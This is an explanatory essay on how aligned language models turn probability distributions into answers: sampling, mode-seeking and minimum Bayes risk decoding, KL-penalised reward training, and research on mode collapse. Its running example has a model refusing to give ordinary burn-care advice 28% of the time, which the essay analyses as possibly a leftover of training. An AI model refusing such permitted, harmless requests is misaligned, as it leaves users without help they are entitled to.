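# Should an Aligned Model Sample from Its Target Distribution or Commit to Decisions?

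## What are sampling, mode-seeking and risk-minimising?

A large language model is a program that assigns a probability to every possible continuation of a text. Developers first fit the model to a large body of human writing, then adjust it so that its answers are helpful and safe. They call it *aligned* when it behaves as they intend. After both stages, the model still produces a probability distribution over many possible answers, and the system has to output one of them when a user asks a question.

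A system can get from the spread to an answer in several defensible ways. In *sampling*, it draws an answer at random, using the probabilities as odds. In *mode-seeking*, it looks for the single most probable answer, which is the *mode* of the distribution. In *risk-minimising*, it works out which answer would do best on average under those probabilities. The same model can give a different answer to the same question under each rule.

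The *target distribution* is the probability distribution over outputs that training or a designer specifies as the desired behaviour. A real model's distribution matches its target only roughly, but the three rules work the same way on both.

### From tokens to whole answers

Language models write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. At each step the model computes a score for every token. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials, so that the results are positive and sum to one.

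Write $x$ for the user's prompt, $y = (y_1, \dots, y_T)$ for a complete answer, and $y_{<t}$ for the tokens before position $t$. The probability of the complete answer is the product of the probabilities along the way:

$$P(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} P(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

The final token is a marker that ends the answer, so the model also assigns a probability to stopping. If the first word of a two-word answer has probability 0.5, the second has probability 0.4 given the first, and the end marker has probability 0.9 given both words, then the whole answer has probability 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.18.

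Such a distribution is too large to list. In *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models*, Aboulalaâ (2026) counts roughly $10^{470}$ possible texts of a hundred tokens for a vocabulary of 50,000. The product formula gives the probability of any one of them from a hundred sets of next-token probabilities. But training still produces, in Aboulalaâ's phrase, "a measure, not a point". The measure does not identify a best word or answer. Choosing one is a separate decision problem, which needs its own definition of a good or bad choice.

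### The three rules

Sampling is the simplest to state:

$$y \sim P(\cdot \mid x)$$

To sample an answer, the system draws the first token, appends it to the prompt, draws the second token from the updated probabilities, and continues until it draws the end marker. This is called ancestral sampling. Each draw works like picking a random point on a line of length one, divided into pieces whose lengths are the token probabilities; the piece containing the point determines the next token. By the product formula, this procedure produces each complete answer with exactly the probability the model assigns to it.

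A mode-seeking rule aims at the most probable complete output:

$$y_{\text{mode}} = \arg\max_{y} P(y \mid x)$$

The research literature usually calls this maximum a posteriori, or MAP, decoding. An exact search over all possible answers is infeasible, so systems approximate it. *Greedy decoding* takes the most probable next token at every step. It is fast, but it can miss the most probable answer, because a slightly less probable first word can lead to a much more probable whole. *Beam search* keeps a fixed number of partial answers, extends each by one token, retains the most probable results and repeats. Each extra token multiplies an answer's probability by a number below one, so the raw scores favour short answers. Many systems correct for this by dividing the log-probability by a power of the length, and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives a usual range of 0.6 to 1.0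 for that power. With this correction, beam search is no longer strictly mode-seeking.

The third rule needs one more ingredient, a *utility function* $u(h, y)$. This is a score for how good it is to print $h$ when $y$ turns out to be the right or wanted answer. Loss is the negative of utility, and risk is expected loss. The rule picks the output with the lowest risk, or equivalently the highest expected utility:

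$$y_{\text{MBR}} = \arg\max_{h} \sum_{y} P(y \mid x)\, u(h, y)$$

This is the *minimum Bayes risk* (MBR) rule. The right answer is unknown at the moment of choosing, so the rule uses the model's own distribution in its place. This is a substantial assumption, because the sum makes sense only if $P(y \mid x)$ can serve as the probability that $y$ is the answer wanted. The sum has far too many terms to compute exactly, so systems estimate it from a batch of sampled answers.

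Researchers disagree on whether sampling is a decision rule. In *Is MAP Decoding All You Need?*, a study of machine translation, Eikema and Aziz (2020) argue that ancestral sampling is an unbiased way to explore what a model has learnt, not a decision rule, and that there is no reason to expect a single draw to be a good prediction. In *Optimal Policy Minimum Bayesian Risk*, Fernandez Astudillo, Sultan and colleagues (2025) still describe generation as, in general, a search for the most likely string, but add that better models have made sampling viable too. Meanwhile, deployed chat systems have switched almost entirely to sampling.

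### One example under all three

Suppose a user asks how to treat a mild burn. The model assigns probability 0.28 to a refusal ("Sorry, I can't give medical advice") and 0.18 to each of four paraphrases of the same sound advice.

The refusal is the mode, since no other single string has a probability as high as 0.28. Sampling produces the refusal 28% of the time and some version of the advice 72% of the time.

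A risk-minimising rule's choice depends on the utility function. Suppose utility is 1 when the printed answer means the same as the wanted one, and 0 otherwise. Each of the four paraphrases of the advice then has expected utility 4 × 0.18 = 0.72, and the refusal has 0.28, so the rule prints the advice in any of the four wordings. A random draw yields the advice with probability 0.72 and the refusal with probability 0.28, so its expected utility is 0.72 × 0.72 + 0.28 × 0.28, or about 0.60, which falls between the two.

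Now suppose utility is 1 only when the printed string exactly matches the wanted string. The refusal still scores 0.28, but each paraphrase drops to 0.18 because the other three no longer count as matches for it. A random draw scores 0.28² + 4 × 0.18², or about 0.21.

| Rule | What it prints | Expected utility if meaning counts | Expected utility if only an exact match counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling | refusal 28%, advice 72% | 0.60 | 0.21 |
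| Mode-seeking | refusal | 0.28 | 0.28 |
| Risk-minimising | advice if meaning counts, refusal if only an exact match counts | 0.72 | 0.28 |

### Temperature and the other settings in use

The same example shows how much the practical settings can differ from the rules they approximate. Suppose that all four paraphrases begin with "Cool" and the refusal begins with "Sorry". Greedy decoding picks "Cool", which has probability 0.72 at the first step, and the user gets the advice. This is better for the user than the refusal, which is the mode. A beam search that keeps two partial answers retains both openings. At the next step the probability of the advice is split among the four paraphrases, while the refusal stays at 0.28, so the search returns the refusal. Greedy decoding would also have produced the refusal if the four paraphrases had begun with four different words.

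*Temperature* is a setting that flattens or sharpens the next-token probabilities before a draw. At temperature $\tau$ the probability of token $v$ becomes

$$P_\tau(v) = \frac{P(v)^{1/\tau}}{\sum_{w} P(w)^{1/\tau}}$$

Setting $\tau = 1$ leaves the probabilities unchanged. Higher values make them more equal, and lower values concentrate them on the most likely token. As $\tau$ approaches zero, sampling approaches greedy decoding, which is what a setting of zero means in practice.

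Lowering the temperature can make a refusal more or less likely depending on how the other answers are worded, so it is not simply a more cautious version of the same behaviour. In the burn example, at temperature 0.5, the formula squares each probability and rescales. When the paraphrases share an opening word, the chance of a refusal falls from 28% to about 13%. When they open with four different words, it rises to about 38%. The two cases differ only in wording, but the results diverge because temperature acts on tokens and takes no account of which strings mean the same thing.

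Systems that sample usually also cut off the improbable tail of the distribution. Every token in the vocabulary has some positive probability, and the implausible ones add up. If they together hold 3% of the probability at each step, as Aboulalaâ supposes, a system that samples from the full distribution is almost certain to pick at least one of them over 500 tokens, and everything after it has to build on the mistake. *Top-k* sampling keeps only the $k$ most probable tokens. *Top-p* sampling keeps the smallest set whose probabilities add up to at least $p$, often 0.9 to 0.95, so it keeps fewer tokens when one dominates and more when many are plausible. Both methods then rescale the remaining probabilities to sum to 1 and sample from the tokens they kept. Strictly, this is no longer sampling from the model's distribution. Aboulalaâ interprets the cutoff as a correction for errors in the tail.

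According to the same account, conversational systems as of 2026 no longer use beam search and normally sample with temperature and top-p. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all set the default temperature to 1.0 in their APIs. DeepSeek reports a temperature of 0.6 and a top-p of 0.95.

Users are also losing the ability to change the rule, so the company that trains a model increasingly decides whether it samples or commits. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* tells programmers to leave out temperature, top-p and top-k, and some values return an error. In *Temperature in GPT-5 models*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a programmer who asked for a temperature of 0.1 got an error saying that the model accepts only the default of 1.

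Where temperature can still be set, a value of zero doesn't quite guarantee a fixed answer. The textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) describes greedy decoding and beam search as deterministic, and recommends them for work such as formal documents, where varying outputs could cause confusion. Both methods are deterministic mathematically, but an older programming reference from Anthropic warns that results at temperature 0.0 will not be fully deterministic.

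### Which utility function?

The right-hand column of the table holds for any distribution. If utility is 1 for an exact match and 0 otherwise, every term in the expected-utility sum vanishes except the one where $y$ equals $h$:

$$\sum_{y} P(y \mid x)\, \mathbf{1}\{h = y\} = P(h \mid x)$$

Suppose an output has utility 1 if it exactly matches the right answer and 0 otherwise. Its expected utility is then its probability, and the output with the lowest risk is the mode. Eikema and Aziz note in a footnote that MAP decoding is MBR decoding with a very strict utility function. A mode-seeking rule therefore has a utility function built in, and under that function a near-perfect paraphrase of the right answer is worth no more than gibberish.

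Sometimes that is the correct function. A spam filter has only two possible outputs, so picking the more probable label minimises the number of errors. Eikema and Aziz accept the mode for such problems but reject it for translation, where one sentence has many good renderings. *Noisy-Channel Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding* (2026) treats MAP and MBR as competing strategies on similar grounds, since a highly probable output may not be the best for the task.

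A system can also compare only part of each output, which is a useful compromise between matching strings and matching meanings. For a mathematics problem, it can sample many worked solutions, extract the final answer from each and return the most common one. Fernandez Astudillo and colleagues point out that this majority vote is the MBR rule with exact match applied to the extracted answers, so two solutions that reach 42 by different methods count as agreeing. In the burn example, the same step would sort the five strings into "advice" and "refusal", and the advice would win by 72 to 28. The advice is the mode of the distribution over meanings, even though the refusal is the mode of the distribution over strings. Much of the disagreement over mode-seeking depends on which of these two distributions a person has in mind.

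A utility function that rewards similarity can favour an answer that falls between two groups of likely answers. *Structure-Conditional Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding* (Eikema, Rutkiewicz and Giulianelli, 2025) illustrates this with a distribution over numbers that has two separate humps. If loss is the squared distance from the right number, the best choice is the mean, which lies between the humps, where there is almost no probability. A utility that rewards only close neighbours moves the best choice to the top of the larger hump. The paper's text example is a customer whose router keeps dropping its connection. The prompt asks for either repair steps or a draft email requesting a replacement, but not both. An MBR rule with a standard similarity score broke this instruction by picking a reply that mixed the two, because the mixture resembled both groups of candidates.

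### Single outputs or the whole pattern

So far each utility function has judged one output at a time. But a deployed model answers the same kind of question thousands of times, and it is possible to care about the collection. Let $q(y)$ be the share of uses in which the system prints $y$. If loss falls on single outputs, the total is an average,

$$\sum_{y} q(y)\, \ell(y),$$

where $\ell(y)$ is the expected loss from printing $y$ once. If loss falls on the pattern, it is some measure of distance $D(q, P)$ between what the system prints over many uses and what the target distribution prescribes, and it reaches zero only when the two are equal. Sampling from the target achieves that by construction. A rule that prints the same answer every time can't, unless the target puts all its probability on one answer.

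Suppose a thousand people ask the burn question. Under sampling, about 280 of them get a refusal. Under the risk-minimising rule, scored on meaning, nobody does, and under the mode-seeking rule everybody does. For each individual refusal under sampling, the system had a better answer available. But the overall rate of refusals matches the target distribution, while the risk-minimising rule produces too few to match it and the mode-seeking rule too many.

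Aboulalaâ argues for the second view in the case of ordinary text. On this argument, if a phrase fits 45 out of every 100 contexts of some kind, a model should produce it at that rate, and a model that produced it every time would use it far too often. This is sound as a claim about how often the phrase should appear in a body of writing, but not as a claim about any one context, since a writer who picks the phrase at random 45% of the time will often put it where it doesn't belong. Aboulalaâ also distinguishes classifiers, which use their probabilities only to pick the top label, from generative models, where the distribution is itself the product and its whole shape matters.

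The right use of the distribution depends on what its spread represents. In the burn example, the 0.28 might represent doubt about whether this particular request is safe to answer, the share of careful human advisers who would decline, or an unintended leftover of training. In the first case, the 280 refusals come from a single unresolved doubt, which sampling settles at random for each person who asks. In the second, they reproduce a real division among advisers, which some designers would want to preserve and others would not. In the third, the 0.28 represents nothing that sampling should preserve.

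## Where does the target distribution come from?

In pretraining, developers fit a model to human writing, so the target is the way people write. A deployed chat model has a further target, which comes from reinforcement learning. In this later stage, developers score the model's answers and adjust the model to raise its scores. The score, called the *reward*, may come from a second model that predicts which of two answers a person would prefer, or from an automatic check, such as whether the final number in a calculation is correct.

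### Training on reward alone

Fix a prompt, and write $\pi(y)$ for the probability that the model in training gives to answer $y$, and $r(y)$ for that answer's reward. The simplest objective is the average reward:

$$\sum_y \pi(y)\, r(y)$$

This objective scores each answer separately. Moving probability from a lower-scoring answer to a higher-scoring one always raises the average score, so the best possible model puts all its probability on the top answer. If several answers tie for the top, any split among them is equally good.

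Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, call this outcome "distribution collapse". They point to losses of fluency and variety that other researchers had seen in translation, summarisation, dialogue and code generation. Neither better exploration during training nor a better reward would fix the problem. They argue that even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly and one text were the best, nobody would want a model that generates only that text.

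That is convincing for a model that writes stories from a blank page, but less so for a model with a specific job. Korbak and colleagues concede in a footnote that in translation or summarisation, one may care only about the single best output. They still see two benefits in keeping a full distribution there. Its spread gives a measure of the model's uncertainty, and methods such as minimum Bayes risk can use the whole distribution to find a better output than the mode. Both are reasons for the system to compute with a distribution, but not to output a random draw from it.

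### The KL penalty and the target it creates

The usual remedy is to penalise the model for straying from the *reference model*, which is the model as it stood before reward training. The measure of straying is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, the average log-ratio between the two models' probabilities. It is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. With a coefficient $\beta$ that sets the strength of the penalty, the objective becomes

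$$J(\pi) = \sum_y \pi(y)\, r(y) \;-\; \beta \sum_y \pi(y) \log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}$$

A few lines of algebra give the distribution that maximises it. First take $-\beta$ outside and bring the reward inside the logarithm:

$$J(\pi) = -\beta \sum_y \pi(y) \log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}}$$

The denominator is nearly a probability distribution, except that it doesn't sum to one. Let $Z$ be its sum over all answers, and divide by it:

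$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}, \qquad Z = \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

Substituting this back in gives

$$J(\pi) = \beta \log Z - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$$

The first term does not depend on $\pi$. The second is optimal when the divergence is zero, which happens only when $\pi = \pi^*$. So $\pi^*$ is the target distribution of reward training with a KL penalty. Each answer's probability under $\pi^*$ is its probability under the reference model multiplied by $\exp(\text{reward}/\beta)$, rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one.

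In the burn example, the reference model refuses with probability 0.28 and gives each of four wordings of the advice with probability 0.18. Suppose the refusal earns a reward of 0.5 and each wording of the advice earns 0.7. At $\beta = 0.1$, the odds of advice over refusal rise by a factor of $e^2$, about 7.4, and the refusal's share drops to 5%. At $\beta = 10$, the penalty dominates and the refusal's share stays at almost 28%. At $\beta = 0.01$, its share is below one in a billion. The four wordings remain equally likely at all three values of $\beta$.

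The objective combines the previous section's two kinds of loss, with a reward term that applies to single outputs and a penalty that applies to the whole pattern of outputs. Sampling from $\pi^*$ is therefore optimal if the full objective, including the penalty, describes what the designer wants from the deployed system. In the example at $\beta = 0.1$, always printing the same wording of the advice would lower $J$ by about 0.14, entirely through the penalty. But a designer may include the penalty only to help with training, such as to guard against a flawed reward, and in that case a lower $J$ when the model answers does no harm.

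### The Bayesian reading

Korbak and colleagues observed that the formula for $\pi^*$ has the form of Bayes' rule, and they interpreted KL-penalised training as Bayesian inference, building on an older framework called control as inference. In this view, the reference model is the prior and the exponentiated reward is the evidence. The target is the posterior, the prior updated on the assumption that the output meets the standard the reward encodes.

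If the reward is the logarithm of the probability that a text is inoffensive, and $\beta$ is 1, the target is exactly the reference model's distribution conditioned on the text being inoffensive. Suppose a reviewer would accept the burn advice with probability 0.9 and the refusal with probability 0.3. The refusal's posterior share is then 0.28 × 0.3 / (0.28 × 0.3 + 0.72 × 0.9), or about 11%.

In this posterior, the 11% is the share of refusals among the acceptable texts that the reference model would write, not the probability that refusing is the right thing to do. Using $\pi^*$ in a minimum Bayes risk rule as the probability that each answer is right therefore needs a further argument.

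The paper's lasting contribution is to separate defining a distribution that describes the desired behaviour from producing outputs that match it. Reward training tends to combine the two. A developer who wants a chatbot never to swear can define the target as the reference distribution with all texts that contain swear words removed and the remaining probabilities rescaled. The developer can then train the model to approximate that target, or leave the model unchanged and discard any draft that contains a swear word. A bad result may come from the wrong target or from a poor approximation of the right one, and these problems need different fixes.

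### Why the target is usually concentrated

Korbak and colleagues credited the penalty with preserving the original model's fluency and variety. In *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) checked whether the target distribution has much variety to preserve. *Mode collapse* means that a model's outputs concentrate on a few answers although many others are as good, and researchers have measured this loss of variety in deployed models. GX-Chen and colleagues found that at common settings the target itself is concentrated, so even perfect training would produce the collapse.

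Their main tool is the ratio of two answers' probabilities under the target. The constant $Z$ cancels, leaving

$$\frac{\pi^*(y_1)}{\pi^*(y_2)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_2)} \, \exp\!\left(\frac{r(y_1) - r(y_2)}{\beta}\right)$$

Small differences in reward are one cause of concentration. Suppose two answers have equal probability under the reference model and rewards of 0.9 and 0.8. The target distribution then favours the first answer by odds of $e^{0.1/\beta}$ to 1. At $\beta = 0.01$, that is about 22,000 to 1. At $\beta = 0.001$, which GX-Chen and colleagues describe as commonly used, it is about $2.7 \times 10^{43}$ to 1. A reward model's scores for two good essays could easily differ by 0.1 for no reason that a reader would recognise.

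Concentration can also arise when answers have equal rewards, as all correct answers do when a checker gives 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The exponential is then 1, so only the reference odds remain. If the reference model produces one correct answer nine times as often as another, the target keeps the odds at 9 to 1 for any $\beta$. Sampling temperature does change the odds, and for one-token answers a temperature of 0.5 turns 9 to 1 into 81 to 1. GX-Chen and colleagues also derived the target for a penalty in the opposite direction, from the reference model to the trained one. That target has a different formula, but answers with equal rewards still keep their reference odds.

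When rewards and reference probabilities both differ, $\beta$ determines which has more influence on the target distribution. In one of the paper's simulations, a common answer has reward 0.75 and log-probability −4.05 under the reference model, while a rarer one has reward 1.0 and log-probability −5.95. The two are equally likely in the target at $\beta$ = 0.25/1.90, or about 0.13. At 0.15 the common answer is about 1.3 times as likely as the rarer one. At 0.10 the rarer answer is 1.8 times as likely as the common one, and at 0.01 it is about ten billion times as likely. Both answers have a substantial probability in the target only within a narrow range of $\beta$.

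*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that a KL penalty prevents mode collapse, but only under a very weak definition of collapse. The proof shows that if the reference model gives every output some probability, then so does the target. This doesn't contradict the points above, because an answer with odds of $10^{43}$ to 1 against it will never be seen by a user, yet it still has a positive probability.

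A more substantial disagreement is whether the base model's frequencies among correct answers are worth keeping, as in the 9 to 1 case. *Whatever Remains Must Be True* (Kruszewski, Erbacher et al., 2025) starts from a target that removes every wrong answer and leaves the right ones in their original proportions. It shows that, with right-or-wrong rewards, the KL-penalised target approaches this one as $\beta$ goes to zero. The mathematics is the same in both papers, but GX-Chen and colleagues count the preserved 9 to 1 ratio as a defect, while Kruszewski and colleagues consider it ideal because no other distribution that is always correct stays as close to the base model.

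Kruszewski and colleagues instead blame the loss of variety on how the model approximates the target. Standard training minimises the reverse KL, $D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$, which penalises a model heavily for producing what the target excludes but only lightly for leaving out part of what the target includes. A model that can't match the target exactly therefore tends to cover only part of it. They trained models to write proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer can check each step, and varied the divergence while keeping the target fixed. Settings close to the forward KL, $D_{\text{KL}}(\pi^* \,\|\, \pi)$, gave the best chance that at least one of 256 attempts would succeed, while settings close to the reverse KL gave the best chance for a single attempt. So the approximation matters as well as the target. GX-Chen and colleagues reply in effect that a flexible enough model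 can match the target under either divergence, which is true at the optimum, but real training runs often stop before reaching it.

### Building a different target

If the target is at fault, a developer can change the reward so that the formula produces a better one. GX-Chen and colleagues call their version Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation, or MARA. The developer sets a threshold $\tau$ for a good answer. In each batch of sampled answers, the algorithm finds the good answer $z$ that the reference model considers most likely, and uses it as an anchor. Answers below the threshold keep their reward. Every answer at or above it gets the anchor's reward plus a bonus for being rare:

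$$\bar r(y) = r(z) + \beta \left( \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(z) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y) \right)$$

For the two tied answers at 9 to 1, with $\beta = 0.01$, the correction adds 0.01 × log 9, or about 0.022, to the rarer one's reward. This is just enough to cancel its disadvantage, so the target becomes 1 to 1. The correction also removes any difference in reward above the threshold, so a good answer and an excellent one become equally likely.

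In the cleanest test, Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, had to produce a random integer, either 1 or 2, and received a reward of 1 for either number in the right format. Under ordinary training, the model collapsed to a single number in all but one run. With MARA, it learnt in many runs to produce both numbers about equally often while still getting the format right.

On open-ended chat the gains were smaller. GX-Chen and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B and drew ten answers to each test prompt. The starting model averaged 4.0 distinct answers per prompt. Training with RLOO, a standard algorithm, gave 3.9, and MARA gave 4.1 or 4.6, depending on the direction of the KL penalty. Scores from a separate reward model were also higher with MARA, at 1.45 and 1.60 compared with 1.28 for RLOO. But a measure of how far the answers differ in meaning barely changed and stayed below the starting model's level.

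In a drug-design task with a budget of 10,000 evaluations, MARA found 6,834 high-scoring molecules, while REINVENT, an established method, found 6,569. On a harder version of the task, the ranking depended on the settings, and REINVENT found more at one of them.

MARA also does not specify what counts as one answer. It gives equal probability to every string that clears the threshold. If all five strings in the burn example cleared it, each would get 20%, and the advice would get 80% only because it came in four wordings.

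On the 1-or-2 task, most of the runs that collapsed under ordinary training ended on 1, the more likely number under the starting model, so some must have ended on 2. A target that preserves the reference odds can't explain a run that prints only the less likely number, so something in the training process must have caused it.

Huang, Yan and colleagues (2026) offer a plausible explanation in *A Distribution-Matching Perspective on LLM Training Algorithms*. In an ideal update, answers with equal rewards keep their relative odds. A real update uses a finite batch, which by chance contains a little too much of one answer. The model shifts towards that batch and draws the next one from the shifted distribution, and nothing corrects the shift. Huang and colleagues prove, under a technical condition, that such noise lowers the expected spread of the distribution even when the average update is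 zero. They saw the decline even when they penalised every sampled answer equally, which one might expect to spread the outputs out. They propose penalising changes in the relative odds of correct answers, but not shifts of probability from wrong answers to right ones. On mathematics problems, this preserved variety among correct answers and reduced accuracy less than the ordinary KL penalty did.

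The RLHF Book's *Lecture 10* notes that reward training matches a reward-weighted version of the reference model only if the KL penalty is switched on. Kruszewski and colleagues note that some reasoning work removes this safeguard by setting the penalty's coefficient, $\beta$, to zero.

Other work replaces the exponential target with one that makes each output's probability proportional to its reward. Generative flow networks, or GFlowNets, already did this with their own training method. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (Sinha, Elango and Liu, 2026) gets the same target from GRPO, a widely used reward-training algorithm, by dividing each answer's reward by that answer's share of the batch. If nine of ten sampled answers are A and one is B, and each earns a reward of 1, each A counts for about 1.1 and the B counts for 10, so the nine A's together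 count as much as the one B. Under this target, rewards of 0.9 and 0.8 give odds of 9 to 8, compared with 22,000 to 1 under the exponential formula at $\beta = 0.01$.

Sinha and colleagues argue that maximising average reward makes collapse inevitable, because each update gives a larger push to answers that are already common. Their equation shows this while the model still gives some wrong answers. But the push is proportional to an answer's advantage over the average, which falls to zero once every answer is equally good, so "inevitable" is too strong for tied answers. On HypoSpace, a benchmark whose puzzles have a known, finite set of valid answers, their method recovered 44%, 90% and 61% of those answers in three domains, compared with 16%, 32% and 10% for ordinary GRPO.

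The method suits puzzles of this kind because the algorithm can count how often each answer comes up. If every essay in a batch is a different string, all have the same share and the division changes nothing. A proportional target also gives mediocre answers a lot of probability. With one answer worth 1.0 and a hundred worth 0.1 each, a model that matches the target produces the best answer only 9% of the time. *Beyond Mode Collapse* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by keeping the exponential and applying it only within each sampled group. On a set of hard optimisation puzzles, its method scored 43.9% for solution quality, against 40.1% for GRPO.

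### What the spread may stand for

The reference model's tendencies, the reward, the choice of $\beta$ and the accidents of training all affect the final probability of an answer, but we cannot tell from the probability which of them produced it. A 60 to 40 split between two answers could have at least four explanations, and none of them is enough on its own to show that the system should sample.

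The target distribution may express uncertainty about one right answer. *Express Your Doubts* (Wagner and Abend, 2025) uses the example of a biased coin. How often people write "heads", how often the coin lands heads, and the best guess about the next toss give three different distributions over the same two words. If the coin lands heads 60% of the time, a model that says "tails" in 40% of its replies matches the coin but will be wrong more often than one that always says "heads". A user who wants to know the chance needs the model to state it, and Wagner and Abend recommend including the probability in the text of the answer. They also warn against treating the model's own probabilities as facts about the world, since language models tend to describe bananas as green.

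The spread may instead cover many equally good answers, such as names for a cat or proofs of a theorem. If someone needs one name, a fixed choice works as well as a random one, and a system could also list several names at once. Sampling becomes useful when the whole set of answers matters, as it does for a theorem prover with 256 attempts, which gains nothing by repeating a failed proof. Even then, the benefit comes from trying different proofs, and sampling at the model's own odds, such as 9 to 1 in favor of one proof, may be a poor way to do that.

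A third possibility is disagreement among people, which is certainly present in the training data. Korbak and colleagues report that the people who compared answers for two well-known projects agreed with one another only 68% and 72% of the time. But reward training does not always preserve the proportions of such a disagreement. Reward models are usually fitted so that the gap between two scores equals the logarithm of the odds with which people prefer one answer to the other. If 60% of people prefer A to B, the gap is log 1.5. With equal reference probabilities, the target reproduces the 60 to 40 split at $\beta = 1$, but at $\beta = 0.1$ the odds become $1.5^{10}$, or about 58 to 1. A model that sampled from that target would rarely give the answer the minority prefers. Even when the proportions are preserved, one reply that describes both views may serve the reader better than a reply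 that picks a side at random.

Finally, the spread may come from accidents of training, such as a leftover habit of refusing, a stock phrase from the pretraining text or the drift that Huang and colleagues describe. Sampling then reproduces each accident as often as its probability implies. This doesn't favor choosing the mode, though, because the most probable string can also be an accident, as the refusal may be in the burn example.

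## Can a random choice beat the best single choice?

Once a designer has settled on a utility function, a random choice never has higher expected utility than the best fixed choice under the standard assumptions of decision theory. This holds whatever the spread of the target distribution represents, and the proof is short.

Let $s$ be the unknown state of the world, such as which answer the user wants, and let $p(s)$ be its probability. An action $a$ has expected utility $U(a) = \sum_s p(s)\, u(a, s)$. A lottery $\delta$ picks each action with probability $\delta(a)$, so its expected utility is

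$$U(\delta) = \sum_s p(s) \sum_a \delta(a)\, u(a, s) = \sum_a \delta(a)\, U(a) \;\le\; \max_a U(a)$$

The value of a lottery is a weighted average of the values of its actions, so it can't exceed the highest of them. The lottery does as well as the best action only if every action it might pick ties for best. In the burn example, sampling scored 0.60, the average of 0.72 for the advice and 0.28 for the refusal, weighted by how often each comes up.

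The proof needs three assumptions. The state must not depend on how the agent chooses. The agent must be able to carry out the best plan without randomising. And the value of a lottery must be the average value of its outcomes. The philosopher Thomas Icard (2019), in *Why Be Random?*, puts the last condition more generally. Call a value function $V$ over lotteries *convex* if mixing two lotteries never gives more than the same mixture of their values:

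$$V(r\delta_1 + (1-r)\delta_2) \le r\,V(\delta_1) + (1-r)\,V(\delta_2)$$

A value function $V$ over lotteries is convex if the value of a mixture is never more than the weighted average of the values of its parts. Expected utility is convex because the two are always equal. If $V$ is convex, no lottery beats the best action in it, so any argument that randomising is strictly better must assume a value function that isn't convex.

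### Probability matching

Suppose a machine deals cards at random, 60% blue and 40% red, and a player guesses the color of each card before it is dealt. Always guessing blue is right 60% of the time. Guessing blue on a random 60% of the cards and red on the rest is right only 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 52% of the time. Psychologists call the second strategy *probability matching*, and people in experiments often follow it.

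A language model that samples a one-word answer from accurate probabilities does the same thing. When the model is confident, sampling adds few errors but can almost double their number. If the probabilities of two answers are 99% and 1%, committing to the likelier one is wrong 1% of the time, and sampling is wrong 1.98% of the time.

### The dispute over noise

Computer scientists nevertheless use many randomised algorithms, some of which provably outperform their deterministic counterparts. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008), in *Worse Than Random*, argues that adding noise to an algorithm helps only if some step of it was doing worse than random. His example is a lock with four positions and 20 numbers, which gives 160,000 combinations. An algorithm that keeps entering 0-0-0-0 will improve if it enters random combinations instead. But anyone who notices the flaw also knows that a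 failed combination will fail again, so they can try every combination in order. A random search takes 160,000 tries on average, while an ordered search averages about 80,000 and never takes more than 160,000.

Yudkowsky's *The Weighted Majority Algorithm* (2008) discusses a harder case. On each round, $n$ experts predict yes or no. Every expert starts with a weight of 1, and the algorithm halves the weight of each one who is wrong. The deterministic version predicts the answer with more total weight. If the best expert makes $m$ mistakes, this version makes at most $2.41(m + \log_2 n)$ mistakes. The randomised version predicts each answer with probability proportional to its weight, and its expected number of mistakes is at most $1.39m + 2\ln n$. With 16 experts, the best of whom makes ten mistakes, the two limits are about 34 and 19, so probability matching seems to do better.

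Yudkowsky explains that both limits describe the worst possible sequence of rounds. For the deterministic version, this sequence has slightly more than half the weight on the wrong answer whenever it errs, so the weights shift as little as possible. The randomised version errs on only about half of those rounds. It loses this advantage if whoever arranges the sequence also knows the random numbers. Yudkowsky therefore predicts that the deterministic version will do better on ordinary problems, where nobody arranges the data to fool it.

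In the discussion that followed, the complexity theorist Scott Aaronson accepted the proof that randomness gives no advantage for any fixed probability distribution over inputs, but pointed out that it provably helps when an algorithm has to handle every input. For example, an algorithm might be given a string of 1,000 bits with exactly 250 ones, all in the left half or all in the right half, and have to determine which half contains them. For any deterministic order of inspection, there is a string whose first 250 inspected bits are all zeros, so the algorithm may need to inspect 251. An algorithm that inspects random positions finds a one after about four tries on average, whatever the string.

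Yudkowsky answered that "worst case" here really means an adversary who can read everything in the algorithm except its random bits. Aaronson agreed that theorists do their analysis this way, but said they do it because they don't presume to know which inputs will arrive, not because they believe in such an adversary. Both are right about the mathematics. Some deterministic algorithm is at least as good as any randomised one if the designer has a trusted distribution over inputs. A designer who lacks one may prefer a guarantee that holds for every input, and randomising can improve that guarantee.

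Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher, largely sided with Aaronson in a 2014 essay. He calls the no-gain argument nearly iron-clad for anyone who has a probability distribution over the world, but concludes that some problems shouldn't require such a distribution. His best example is a software component that works only if its inputs follow a certain distribution. Such a component is hard to reuse, because nobody can check from a single input whether the condition holds, and every program that calls the component inherits the requirement. A general-purpose model has the same problem, since its developer can't foresee the mix of requests it will get.

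In another of Steinhardt's examples, a seller values an object at \$800, and a buyer values it at \$1,000 but has only \$500. If the buyer pays \$450 for a 50% chance of getting the object, each gains \$50 in expectation. The no-gain proof still holds for each person separately, since at that price the buyer would rather get the object for certain and the seller would rather keep it. But no fixed outcome that the buyer can afford is acceptable to both. Arguments for lotteries as a fair way to share something indivisible start from a similar conflict between people.

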